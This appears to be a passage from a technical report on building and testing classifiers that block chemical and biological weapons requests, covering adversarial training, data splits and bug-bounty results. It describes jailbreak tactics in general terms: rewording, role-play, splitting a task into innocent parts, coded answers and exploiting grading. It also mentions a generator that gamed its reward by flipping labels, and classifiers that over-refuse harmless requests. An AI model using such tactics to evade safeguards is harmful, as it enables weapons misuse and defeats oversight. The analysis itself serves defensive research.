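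The share of harmful examples in the training data also affects how to interpret a classifier's score. Suppose half the training examples are harmful and a new exchange scores 0.99, or odds of 99 to 1. If only ten in a million real exchanges are harmful, the prior odds are about 100,000 times lower than in training. The corrected odds are roughly 99 × 10⁻⁵, which is about a 0.1% probability that the exchange is harmful. A developer therefore can't choose a sensible threshold from the scores alone and has to set it using the false-positive rate on ordinary conversations. Anthropic's later study fixed that rate at 0.1% of WildChat conversations.

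### 8. Splitting training data from test data

The developer keeps some examples out of training to test the finished classifier. Choosing them at random from the augmented data works badly. Suppose augmentation has produced 50 versions of the question about substance X. If a random fifth of the data goes into the test set, about ten versions end up there and the other 40 stay in training. The classifier can do well on the ten because it was trained on similar versions, so the result is a poor measure of how it would handle a disguise that nobody has tried yet. The developer therefore has to plan the split before augmentation.

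Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much a random split overstates a classifier's performance. Fomin combined 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, including jailbreaks, prompt injections, harmful requests and ordinary text. He first tested linear probes on random portions of the combined data, then trained them on all but one dataset and tested them on the one left out.

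The measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. For probes on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, AUC fell from 0.996 with the random split to 0.912 with whole datasets held out. The probes therefore ranked the pair wrongly 8.8% of the time instead of 0.4%. Across four models, the drop in AUC ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

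False positives rose too. The probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of test emails from the Enron collection, a harmless archive of company mail, when it had trained on other emails from the collection, and 17.4% when it had not.

A likely reason is that a classifier can learn to recognise where a prompt came from. A separate classifier identified the source dataset with up to 96.6% accuracy. Several datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so the source often indicated the label. This can't fully explain the gap, which also appeared in datasets containing both kinds of prompt. Removing 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets hardly changed the result, and seven standard remedies failed to close the gap. Fomin's data weren't specific to chemistry or biology, but a laboratory that takes its harmful examples from red-teamers and its harmless ones from contractors could have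 the same problem.

One remedy is to split the training and test data by attack family. Anthropic built a held-out set of 5,681 jailbreak attempts using transformations it had excluded from the training data. If role-play is in the held-out group, the play about substance X belongs in the test set, and so does every combination that includes role-play. This tests whether the classifier can handle a new kind of disguise. A test for new substances would require holding out every version of the question about X.

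An attack may be unlike one classifier's training data but similar to another's. Anthropic's output classifiers did better on the held-out attacks than on the familiar ones. The held-out prompts used new transformations, but the answers weren't necessarily of a new kind. Anthropic also suspects that the unfamiliar attacks made the main model write stranger answers, which were easier to catch.

Splitting the data by red-teamer puts all of one person's prompts in either the training set or the test set. Someone who has found a promising trick may submit hundreds of variations on it, with the same phrases, and a random split would scatter them across both sets. For its 2026 study, Anthropic tested its classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work had never gone into classifier training. A split by attack family is still needed, because different people can use the same well-known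 trick.

Some information can leak even then. When Anthropic combined a probe with a separate classifier, it chose the weighting that did best on this same test set. This inflates the combined result, but probably only slightly, since equal weights did nearly as well. There is more reason for caution about OpenAI's report that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. The test scenarios were new, but the attacks came from the same attacker that had helped to train the model.

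### What OpenAI's 1,000 hours were for

The distinction between training and test data also matters for OpenAI's best-known figure on biological safeguards, a 98.7% success rate. Red-teamers spent about 1,000 hours on biological risk before the company released o3 and o4-mini. Nerdschalk's *OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini Models Achieve 98.7% Success Rate* states that this work helped to train the monitor, and Dataconomy (2025) that it served to develop it. But in the system card, OpenAI describes the results only as test data. It ran the monitor on conversations from the red-teaming campaign and mentions no training on them. If the monitor had trained on those conversations, its score would show little about how it handles new ones.

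Nerdschalk also describes the 98.7% too broadly, as the share of "biorisk-related prompts" that the monitor blocks. The figure comes from a simulation on the 309 conversations that red-teamers had flagged as unsafe. The simulation didn't measure how often the monitor would block harmless biorisk-related prompts, such as an ordinary question about a virus.

The sample is also small, because each flagged conversation took more than three hours of red teaming on average. If the 309 conversations were independent, the monitor's four misses would be compatible with a true-positive rate of about 96.7% to 99.6%. The uncertainty is larger than that, because conversations by the same red-teamer tend to be similar.

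Finally, the red-teamers couldn't respond to the monitor's decisions, whereas a real attacker could reword a blocked question and try again. OpenAI acknowledges that the simulation leaves this out, and relies on additional human monitoring to catch people who keep trying.

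## What does adversarial training change inside the classifier?

In adversarial training, the developer searches for inputs that the current classifier gets wrong, adds them to the training data with the correct labels, and retrains the classifier. The aim is to find rewordings that fool it before an attacker does. If the training works, the classifier's score will depend less on a request's wording and more on what the user is asking for.

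A real classifier has millions or billions of weights, and nobody can simply read off what each one does. What adversarial training changes is easier to see in a made-up classifier with three features.

### A toy classifier

Suppose the classifier receives the answers to three questions about each request, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- *a*: Does the request name a hazard, such as a toxic chemical or a dangerous virus?
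- *b*: Does it ask for production steps?
- *c*: Could an expert tell from the text which hazard it is about?

The classifier adds these up with weights to get a number *z*, and its score is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which lies between 0 and 1. With weights invented for illustration, *z* = 4*a* + *b* − 3 before adversarial training and *z* = 0.5*a* + 3*b* + 3*c* − 5 afterwards.

| Request | *a* | *b* | *c* | Correct label | Score before | Score after |
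|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request for production steps | 1 | 1 | 1 | Harmful | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| The same request, with the hazard described but not named | 0 | 1 | 1 | Harmful | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| Question about a news story that names the hazard | 1 | 0 | 1 | Harmless | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Request for a bread recipe | 0 | 1 | 0 | Harmless | 0.12 | 0.12 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the first classifier misses the reworded request and blocks the news question. The second gets all four right.

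A classifier can easily learn to flag any mention of a hazard if nearly every training example that names the hazard is harmful. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) describes the same problem in defences against prompt injection. Phrases like "ignore instructions" are common in the attack examples and rare in the harmless ones, so training rewards a model for detecting the phrase. Attacks without the phrase then get through, and harmless text that contains it triggers a refusal.

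The news question is a good test for this kind of shortcut because it contains the suspicious cue but has the opposite label. *UNMASK* (2026) turns this into a statistical test. It collects all the examples where the cue and the correct label disagree, and checks whether the model gives the cue's suggested label more often on these than on examples without the cue.

Training changes each weight in the toy classifier in proportion to (label − score) × feature, where the label is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The missed rewording has a label of 1 and a score of 0.12, so it raises the weights on *b* and *c* by 0.88 units each. It doesn't change the weight on the name, because *a* is 0. The news question has a label of 0 and a score of 0.73, so it lowers the weights on *a* and *c* by 0.73 units each. Together, the two examples change the weights by −0.73 for *a*, +0.88 for *b* and +0.15 for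 *c*.

The harmless example taught this classifier to rely less on the name, which harmful rewordings alone would never have done. The bread recipe's score starts to rise as the weight on *b* grows, and because the recipe is labelled harmless, training lowers the constant from −3 towards −5.

Suppose a vaccine maker asks how to grow a dangerous virus. The request names the hazard, asks for production steps and makes the hazard identifiable, so it has the same three features as the attacker's direct request. It scores 0.88 before adversarial training and 0.82 afterwards. Changing the weights or training on more rewordings can't separate the two requests, because identical inputs get identical scores. The classifier would need another feature, such as whether the developer has verified who is asking.

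### The worst permitted rewording

The standard mathematical statement of adversarial training comes from work on images. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) studied classifiers that made mistakes when someone changed an image's pixels too slightly for a person to notice.

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that minimise the average loss *L*(θ, *x*, *y*), a measure of how badly the classifier does on an example *x* with the correct label *y*. Adversarial training minimises the average loss on the worst permitted version of each example:

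min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over *x*′ in *R*(*x*) of *L*(θ, *x*′, *y*) ]

E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ is the average over examples. *R*(*x*) is the set of altered versions of *x* an attacker may use. For images, this might be every picture in which each pixel differs from the original by less than some small amount. For a refusal classifier, it would be every rewording that keeps the meaning. The inner step, max, attacks the current classifier, and the outer step, min, trains the classifier against that attack.

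In the toy example, the usual loss for a harmful request is −ln(score). Before adversarial training, the direct request has a low loss of 0.13, but its worst rewording in the table has a loss of 2.13, which is the one the min–max objective counts. After adversarial training, the classifier is slightly worse at recognising the direct request, with a loss of 0.20, and much better at recognising the reworded one, with a loss of 0.31.

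This objective is attractive because, if the loss is small even on the worst permitted change to an input, no permitted change to that input can fool the classifier. But this guarantee covers only the changes in *R*(*x*), and it requires finding the worst one.

For images, Mądry and colleagues had good evidence that they could come close to finding the worst permitted change. Their attack uses the gradient of the loss, which shows which way to nudge each pixel to make the classifier do worse. It takes a small step in that direction, returns to the permitted range if it has gone too far, and repeats. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the final losses for each image were very similar. A much worse change could still exist, but it would be hard to find with gradients. Once the attack has found an altered image, the outer step is ordinary training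 on that image.

### Why text makes this harder

Adversarial text is harder to optimise than adversarial images because words can't change by small amounts, as pixel brightness can. The gradient may lead to a point between two words, which corresponds to no text. Trying every possibility is infeasible because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10¹⁰⁰ ways to fill twenty positions. *Robust Safety Classifier Against Jailbreaking Attacks* (Kim, Derakhshan and Harris, 2024) cites an estimate that optimising adversarial text added to the end of a prompt takes 100,000 to a million times as much computation as the equivalent attack on images.

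The rewording also has to keep the request's meaning. A slightly altered picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat, so its label needs no rechecking. Changing one word of a request can turn "how do I make this?" into "how do I detect this?", which makes the old label wrong. *R*(*x*) is easy to define for images, but for text someone has to judge whether each rewording belongs in it.

Developers therefore approximate the inner step. They can have people attack the classifier, which produces inventive rewordings but very slowly, as the bug bounties showed, or they can train a model to write the attacks.

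A third option is latent adversarial training, in which the developer alters the model's activations instead of the words in the request, and trains the model to behave correctly anyway. Activations are continuous numbers, so the developer can use gradients to choose the changes, as with pixels in an image. But the altered activations may not correspond to any text a person could write, and the changes may not preserve the meaning of the request.

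In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas and Petrova (2025) found that latent adversarial training reorganised how Llama 2 7B represents refusal. Llama 2 7B is an open chatbot model from Meta, not a refusal classifier. A model's tendency to refuse lies mostly along one direction in its activations, so someone with access to the model's internals can suppress refusals by removing that direction. After the training, the model resisted this attack better when the direction came from another model, but it became more vulnerable when the direction came from the model itself.

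All these methods can underestimate the worst case, because the search may miss a rewording that would succeed. A better attacker reduces this error. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), a chatbot trained against a 14-billion-parameter attacker became more robust than one trained against a 7-billion-parameter attacker.

### The training loop

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, applied the min–max idea to a classifier for general safety, covering categories such as hate and violence. Their generator, a model without safety training, plays the attacker. Leaving out some details, each round works as follows:

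1. For every labelled example, the generator writes eight new versions. It has separate instructions for harmful and harmless examples, so that each version should keep its original label.
2. The current classifier labels the new versions.
3. The versions it gets wrong go into the training set with their original labels.
4. The developer retrains the classifier from scratch on the larger set.
5. The developer trains the generator to prefer versions that fooled the classifier over versions that didn't, and the next round begins.

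In the toy example, the second step would find the news question and the request that doesn't name the hazard, and the third step would add both.

Deng and colleagues prove that an idealised version of this process converges to an equilibrium in which neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. The proof assumes that each side is a probability distribution that training can adjust freely. Real networks have limited capacity and are trained imperfectly, so the proof supports the design but doesn't guarantee that a particular classifier will be robust. Reaching equilibrium doesn't prove safety either, because the classifier may still make errors that it cannot remove, as with the vaccine maker.

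Adversarial training can teach a classifier to make mistakes if the attacker changes a prompt's meaning so that its label becomes wrong. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025) rewarded a generator according to the classifier's loss on the prompts it wrote. The generator soon learned to earn the reward by writing unsafe prompts when asked for safe ones, and vice versa. The labels were then wrong, so the classifier's loss was high even when it judged the prompts correctly.

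The damage showed up on ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot prompts. Ilin and colleagues measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 when every harmful prompt scores higher than every harmless one. The area rose from 0.737 to 0.783 when they first trained the generator on examples that were difficult for the classifier. Adding the reward lowered it to 0.776, and a second round of rewards lowered it to 0.694, below its starting value.

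Several methods can reduce this problem. Ilin and colleagues selected difficult examples by discarding the 20% with the highest loss, since many of those were probably mislabeled, and keeping only the remaining ones with above-average loss. *CHILLGuard* (2026), a Chinese-language safety classifier, uses a loop in which the generator also rates each prompt's quality from 1 to 5. This rating helps determine the prompt's difficulty, as does whether the classifier got it right. For chemistry and biology, comparing a helpful-only model's answers to both versions, as in the previous section, would serve the same purpose.

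The attacker can also stop producing sensible text. Ilin and colleagues' attacker quickly collapsed under less constrained training methods, and their examples of degraded output include long runs of punctuation and the word "and". Deng and colleagues add a penalty that grows as the attacker moves away from its original behaviour. A strong penalty keeps the text readable but limits how unusual the attacks can be.

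### How many rounds help?

The first one or two rounds seem to bring most of the improvement. *FORK* (2026) alternated four updates of an attacker with four updates of a guardrail, and tested every version of the attacker against every version of the guardrail. Averaged over all the attackers, the attack success rate was 51.0% against the original guardrail, 36.5% after its first update and 32.7% after its second.

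After each of the guardrail's first three updates, the next version of the attacker also improved, raising its success rate against that guardrail by 1.6 to 4.7 percentage points. The third version of the attacker was the most successful against the first three guardrails, but the second did best against the fourth, so a developer who trains only against the latest attacker could leave the classifier open to an older one. These tests used the same 65 pairs of tasks as the training, so they don't measure how well the guardrail would handle new attacks.

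Deng and colleagues also saw large gains in the first round, particularly in Spanish and German. It is hard to know how much of this came from the contest itself, because the new examples also gave the classifier far more practice in languages other than English. English made up 81% of the original data but only 13% of the new examples.

### One-off augmentation

In one-off augmentation, the developer rewords the training examples before training, without checking which rewordings the classifier misses. Suppose the developer uses twenty kinds of rewording and the classifier already handles nineteen. Augmentation spreads the new examples over all twenty, so only about 5% cover the kind the classifier misses. The adversarial training loop would concentrate on that kind, and could then find a twenty-first that the classifier also misses.

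Augmentation takes fewer resources, though, because it needs no attacking model. It is also more predictable, because the developer can choose transformations that are unlikely to change the meaning. Kim and colleagues call their augmentation method adversarial training, which is confusing because it doesn't use the classifier's mistakes. In their simplest version, they add twenty random strings to the end of each training prompt. The classifier did slightly worse on ordinary text, but random endings hardly affected it, although they had badly impaired an older classifier's performance.

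Anthropic's published systems for chemical and biological weapons mainly use one-off augmentation. Anthropic also trained its 2025 prototype on attacks written by a model, but it describes checking only whether those attacks still worked as requests, not whether the current classifier would miss them. The system Anthropic published in January 2026 follows the same procedure for synthetic data. OpenAI has published less about how it trains its biology monitors.

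Anthropic runs a slower loop by hand, in which it looks for weaknesses in a finished classifier, updates the constitution and trains again. It also seems to have trained on some red-teamers' exchanges, since the January 2026 study tested only on exchanges from other red-teamers. Because people choose what to fix in this loop, it produces fewer new examples, but an attacking model can't fill the dataset with wrong labels.

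It is unclear which approach would work better for weapons classifiers, because nobody has published a direct comparison on the same data. A comparison would also have to include a simpler alternative that requires no attacker. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that harmless changes in wording could flip a safety model's verdict, and trained models to score paraphrases of the same text consistently. Consistent scores can still be wrong, since the toy classifier could give both versions of the harmful request 0.12. The method therefore depends on a model that already scores most of the paraphrases correctly.

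### Turning a language model into a classifier

A developer can build a classifier without training by putting examples in a model's prompt. Anthropic tried this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, giving it instructions and a set of examples it had previously misjudged. More examples generally helped, but each one made the prompt longer and more expensive to process. Even with 32 examples, it did worse than a smaller model that Anthropic had trained for the task.

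Anthropic's input classifier is a language model that still works by predicting the next token. A template describes the task, presents the conversation and ends with the unfinished verdict "The dialog was". The model predicts whether the next word is "harmful" or "not", and training adjusts its weights to make the correct word more likely.

The output classifier instead has a value head, a small added layer that turns the model's activations into a score. The value head computes *z*ₜ = *w*·*h*ₜ + *b*, where *h*ₜ is the model's activations after token *t*, and the score is σ(*z*ₜ) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*ₜ)). This has the same form as the toy classifier, but with thousands of learned features.

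Anthropic trained both kinds of classifier in both ways. Next-token prediction worked better for each, especially for the input classifier. The company suggests three possible reasons: the task resembles the model's original training, there are no new weights that might overfit the training examples, and the template specifies what to look for. Anthropic didn't test these hypotheses separately.

The output classifier uses a value head because it has to give a new score after every token of the answer. A value head can do this from activations the classifier has already computed. With next-token prediction, the classifier would have to repeatedly revisit its unfinished verdict as the answer grew.

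The exchange classifier in Anthropic's 2026 study made this compromise unnecessary. It scores the answer in batches of tokens as the answer is generated, and Anthropic found that its ordinary input classifiers already did this well without special training. The first version of the exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the older pair of classifiers, partly because it used a larger model to read the answers.

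### Scoring an unfinished answer

The output classifier learns from labels for complete answers but has to judge unfinished ones. For an answer of *T* tokens with label *y*, Anthropic minimised

*L* = λ·*L*_NTP + Σₜ BCE(*y*, *p*ₜ), with *t* running from 1 to *T*.

Here *p*ₜ is the classifier's score after token *t*. BCE is binary cross-entropy, which equals −ln *p*ₜ for a harmful answer and −ln(1 − *p*ₜ) for a harmless one. *L*_NTP is the usual next-token prediction loss, which discourages the model from losing its knowledge of language while it learns to classify, and λ sets the weight of this loss.

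The simplest choice for *p*ₜ is the value head's current score, σ(*z*ₜ). Suppose the scores at five points in an answer are 0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2, and the threshold is 0.5. The system stops the answer at the third point, so the user never sees the rest. But the loss still counts the last two scores, as if they could reverse the decision to stop.

The alternative is the cumulative maximum, the highest score so far:

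*p*ₜ = max over *s* ≤ *t* of σ(*z*ₛ)

The five values become 0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. If the answer is harmful, this lowers the total loss from 6.8 to 4.2, since the classifier has flagged it by the third point. If the answer is harmless, the loss rises from 3.2 to 7.2, which is appropriate because a single false alarm is enough to cut off a good answer.

Anthropic found that the cumulative maximum improved performance but could make training unstable. At each point, only the highest-scoring token so far receives a correction. Early in training, the highest score may be at an almost arbitrary place, and the classifier then learns very little from the other tokens. Anthropic therefore moved gradually from one choice to the other:

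*p*ₜ = (1 − ω)·σ(*z*ₜ) + ω·max over *s* ≤ *t* of σ(*z*ₛ)

The value of ω starts at 0 and rises steadily to 1 by three-quarters of the way through training. At ω = 0.5, the fourth score in the example would be halfway between 0.3 and 0.9, or 0.6.

This doesn't fully solve the problem of innocent openings. If the answer is harmful, the loss still penalises low scores at the first two points, even if the text there was harmless. The weighted loss described in the previous section largely ignores such openings, and it worked better than either the cumulative maximum or the gradual version when Anthropic later trained linear probes.

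A streaming classifier can recognise a harmful answer and still stop it too late. Anthropic checked this on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts by cutting off each answer where the output classifier would have stopped it. In 117 cases, or 1.17%, a language model judged that the part the user would have seen was already harmful. Training can't prevent every such leak. During the bug bounty, a programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

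### The starting model, its size and its data

Fine-tuning starts from a model's existing weights, so a model with safety training may start out somewhat like the first toy classifier, reacting strongly to alarming words. That would fit the earlier finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku made the best classifier when it had only been pretrained. Anthropic recommends starting from such a base model, although it published this comparison for only one model and one constitution.

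Anthropic trained classifiers from five sizes of model in the Claude 3 Sonnet series, using the same data and settings for each. Larger classifiers consistently caught more attacks at the same limit on false positives. For input classifiers, the gap between familiar and held-out attacks also shrank as the models grew.

Mądry and colleagues had similarly found that an image classifier needed much more capacity to withstand attacks than to classify ordinary pictures. The toy example suggests why. Recognising a name takes one feature, but recognising the same request in any wording takes several, and a real classifier has to work those features out from the text. But a larger classifier costs more to run.

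Not every comparison favours the larger model. Ilin and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model did no better than a 300-million-parameter one on two general safety datasets. But the models came from different developers, so they differed in more than size. Anthropic's comparison within a single series is better evidence of the effect of size.

More training data and more kinds of augmentation also help. Anthropic ran its augmentation experiment with only a quarter of the training text, which suggests that variety itself helps, not just the extra examples it produces.

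Adding more synthetic text is less reliable when its quality varies. On ToxicChat, adding 100,000 synthetic prompts raised the precision–recall score of Ilin and colleagues' classifier from 0.44 to 0.67, but adding a million raised it only to 0.56. When they kept only the synthetic prompts that closely resembled real ones from the same collection, the score rose to 0.79. Some of that gain probably came from making the training data more like the test data. A developer of a weapons classifier has few real attacks to compare synthetic prompts with, and the most important attacks may look nothing like those few.

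## How well do trained classifiers withstand rephrasing?

Training makes a classifier much better at catching rewordings that resemble its training examples, and usually somewhat better at catching others. No classifier in the published tests has stopped everything. Results also depend on whether the test uses a fixed list of disguised requests or people who can change the wording and try again after a refusal.

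### Early experiments, 2022–2024

Four studies tested the idea before Anthropic and OpenAI introduced their weapons classifiers. None of them was specifically about chemistry or biology.

The first came from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that wanted a story-writing model never to describe a character being injured. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a small classifier to read three sentences of a story and judge whether a proposed fourth sentence introduced an injury. They then attacked it in three rounds. First, contractors wrote injuries that the classifier missed. GPT-3 then paraphrased those examples, and the researchers kept only the paraphrases that the classifier also missed. Finally, contractors reworked examples with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements. After each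 round, the researchers trained a new classifier on all the data collected so far.

Before adversarial training, a contractor needed 20 minutes on average to find an injury that the classifier missed, or 13 minutes with the tool. Afterwards it took 44 minutes, or 26 with the tool. This improvement did not show up in an ordinary test on about 100,000 new snippets. Of the 2,447 that contained injuries, the classifier missed two before the training and two after.

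The training roughly doubled the attacker's work, which is useful but wouldn't stop someone willing to spend a few hours. The contractors may not have been the strongest attackers either, since the researchers found more blatant misses when they used the tool themselves. The classifier also rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. That is acceptable for a story generator, which can write another sentence, but not for a chatbot, which would be refusing its users' harmless requests.

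In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) asked whether robustness carries over to attacks that a classifier hasn't trained on. They used language models of many sizes as classifiers for tasks such as spam detection, and attacked them by appending a short string of optimised tokens to each message. On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%.

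This robustness carried over to a weaker attack algorithm that also put its string at the end. When the researchers moved the string to a point 90% of the way through the message, the larger models kept most of their robustness and the smaller ones kept less. When they moved it to the beginning, no model reliably resisted. A person would hardly notice the difference between these attacks, so a classifier's robustness can extend to a much narrower range of similar attacks than the people training it would expect. But the attacks insert strings of tokens rather than rephrase the message, so the study is only indirect evidence about paraphrase.

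In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tried to stop models from explaining how to build a bomb without changing how they responded to other requests. Every defence they tested failed against at least one attack.

One of those defences was to train GPT-3.5 to refuse 3,725 known attacks. They tested it with an attacking model that keeps rewriting its prompt. Against the original GPT-3.5, this attack had produced 338 answers that the researchers' own classifier flagged as harmful. Against three versions with the extra training, it produced only one, and that was a false alarm. The training had covered elaborate disguises, but all three versions still gave dangerous answers to a plainly worded, barely disguised question that presented one simple type of bomb as a social problem. They did so in one, five and six out of ten attempts, compared with ten out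 of ten for the original.

The researchers' defence was GPT-4o, prompted to read the request and answer together and work through a checklist. People found six successful attacks in more than 3,000 attempts. One jailbreak from a collection of 321 also got past it consistently.

The remaining study, *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), examined how quickly a developer can recover, given that some attacks will get through. The researchers gave their system one successful example of each of six jailbreaking strategies. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations per strategy, each aimed at a different harmful request, and the researchers trained an input classifier on them.

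The success rate of the same attacks on new requests fell by a factor of more than 240. For variants that the classifier hadn't seen, such as the same trick with a different code, it fell by a factor of more than 15. Much of this reduction came from the imitations. When the researchers only repeated the one observed example, 12% of attacks still succeeded on average across both tests, compared with about 1.3% when they used the full set of imitations.

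They also had a language model write text-matching patterns from the same examples. These patterns worked well on the original attacks, but on the variants they lost much more of their effect than the trained classifier did, presumably because a pattern matches particular wording. The classifier had learned something more general, though the test included no wholly new strategies.

Rapid response also requires the developer to notice the first successful attack. Peng and colleagues point out that this may be too late if a single answer can do serious harm. The method suits misuse that takes many exchanges, because the developer may be able to fix the weakness before the attacker finishes.

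### Anthropic's 2025 results

Anthropic tested the 2025 chemical-weapons classifiers on a large set of synthetic attacks that combined known jailbreaks, tricks from its internal testing, and changes such as translation and rewording. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of the attempts with refusal training alone and 95% with the classifiers. The test included attacks with disguises that Anthropic had kept out of training, such as the set of 5,681 described earlier, so the classifiers had not simply memorised the training disguises. No single transformation got answers to all of the test questions.

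There were only ten of those questions, however, so the thousands of disguised versions test new wording thoroughly but new topics very little.

Participants in the bug bounty for the earlier prototype could adapt their attacks. None of the 183 active participants submitted an attack that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Nine reports contained answers to more than six questions at that level of detail. When Anthropic required detail similar to the unguarded model's, no report contained answers to more than five questions, and the best participant reached six by combining several reports.

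Participants in the test could resubmit after learning which of their answers had passed, an advantage a real attacker wouldn't have. But the prototype also made attacks harder by blocking so much ordinary traffic that many may have failed simply because they mentioned science. Participants could earn the full reward for a question with an answer that had only half the detail, so they had little reason to try for a fuller one.

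Anthropic also tried the random tenth of the bounty prompts described earlier, which worked on a helpful-only model about 16% of the time, against models with defences. The share that got a sufficiently detailed answer was:

- about 14% with a model that had refusal training,
- 2% after adding the input classifier,
- 0.5% after adding the output classifier as well.

In this test 14% of attacks succeeded, whereas in the synthetic test the model blocked 14% of attacks. The starting success rates probably differ so much because many bounty prompts had strayed from the original question.

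The defence then did worse in the public demonstration in February 2025, where visitors beat it. A universal jailbreak had proved hard to find during the bounty, but with enough people trying, some visitors to the demonstration still succeeded in one way or another.

### Is the answer to a harmless-looking question still harmful?

The best bounty reports mainly exploited the grading, with harmless-looking questions or very long answers. None of the successful reports used well-known universal jailbreaks, which leave the harmful request in plain view. Anthropic takes this as a sign that attackers look for the weakest part of a system, in this case the grading.

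The restaurant chatbot described earlier must not reveal how the chain makes its mustard. A tester asks instead how a cook might turn small seeds into a smooth condiment, and the chatbot explains grinding, soaking, adding vinegar and letting the mixture rest. All of this probably applies to the secret recipe, but the answer leaves out the seed variety, proportions and timing that make the recipe secret.

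Anthropic argues that such answers are less dangerous because a novice needs detailed, specific and reliable information. Someone who gets general advice has to work out which parts apply to the real task, and that takes some of the expertise they wanted from the model. On this view, a classifier that lets the condiment question through has made no mistake. A classifier that blocked it would also have to block many ordinary questions about cooking.

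This argument is weaker for an attacker who already knows most of the process and lacks one general technique. It is also weaker when the attacker asks a series of questions. Some participants split a harmful task into innocent-looking parts, and a classifier that judges each exchange separately can't detect the harm in the combined answers. An attacker might use a second model, without safeguards, to choose the questions and combine the answers. To choose well, though, the second model would have to supply much of the expertise itself.

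Rephrasing therefore poses two problems. If a rephrased question still elicits the specific forbidden answer, the output classifier should catch it, because the answer contains the harmful detail however the question was worded. If it elicits only general knowledge, better training can't help much, because the same answer would be appropriate for a student. The bounty figures combine both cases, and the grading method can't reliably separate them.

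### The limits of rubric grading

Anthropic graded the bounty answers with rubrics, lists of expected topics like those it used to check its test prompts. An answer passed if it scored at least half the average for unguarded answers.

Suppose the mustard rubric has twelve topics and unguarded answers cover eight on average, so four are enough to pass. The general answer about grinding, soaking, vinegar and resting would pass without giving any quantities. A rambling essay on ten condiments might also pass. A correct recipe that used an unusual method could fail because it wouldn't cover the expected topics. Anthropic acknowledges that it had trouble telling general knowledge from usable instructions when grading, and that it may have erred in both directions.

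The synthetic test also used the lower pass mark described earlier, about a quarter of the usual topics instead of half, so its success rates aren't directly comparable with the bounty's.

Wang and colleagues pointed out that if an automated grader decides which attacks succeed, a developer can use the same grader as the classifier and get a perfect score, since it will block everything it would have counted as a success. They had people judge the answers instead. Anthropic's graders and classifiers are separate, but both are language models and may make some of the same mistakes. If neither recognises a harmful answer written in an unfamiliar code, the test will record a successful defence.

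However, human graders are slow, and few can judge an answer about virology. Anthropic kept the rubrics in its later rounds and adjusted the incentives. It showed participants sample questions with their rubrics and paid a bonus for answers with at least 75% of an unguarded model's detail. The bonus should discourage vague answers, but the scoring still equates detail with the number of topics covered.

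### Is the newer system more robust?

In January 2026, Anthropic compared four versions of its classifiers, using eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The last three versions use the exchange classifier, and the last two have two stages.

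The oldest version had the 13 vulnerabilities mentioned earlier and the newest had one, but red-teamers made far fewer attempts on the newest. The table therefore gives the rate per million queries. The last column gives an exact 95% interval, assuming discoveries occur independently at a constant rate.

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
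| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 10.0–32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1.1–32.0 |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 2.9–20.5 |
| Two-stage system with a linear probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.1–28.1 |

The newest system's vulnerability rate is 73% lower than the oldest's, but the intervals overlap heavily. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, a result at least this favourable to the newest one would still occur about 15% of the time. The evidence of improvement is stronger for the three exchange-based systems combined, which had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the old design, a result at least that favourable would occur about 4.5% of the time.

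Even these calculations are too simple. The queries aren't independent, since one person may send thousands while refining a single idea. Anthropic also changed the contest before testing the last two systems. It replaced four of the eight questions, improved the instructions, raised the maximum reward to $35,000 and reduced the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions. The better instructions and higher maximum reward should have made vulnerabilities easier to find, while the smaller rewards for partial success may have led some people to give up or not report what they had. The systems also guarded different Claude models, though Anthropic doesn't think this affected the first comparison much.

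The universal attacks follow the same pattern as the rates. Participants found four attacks that got the oldest system to answer all eight questions at half detail, and they estimated that these took 27 hours each on average. The one they found against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. They found none against either two-stage system, although they spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the newest.

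The bounty found no universal jailbreaks for the first two-stage system in 569,000 queries, but experts working outside it did find some, using automated tools and considerable effort. One group's failure to find a jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that a more skilled or better equipped group would also fail. Researchers have since automated more of this search, so a good record against people working by hand is now less reassuring.

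The newer design is still plausibly better, since an exchange classifier has the context it needs to recognise coded answers, but the data are too sparse to say how large the improvement is.

### Ready-made classifiers

Many companies can't train a weapons classifier and use a general-purpose one instead. Two independent studies suggest that these are much less dependable.

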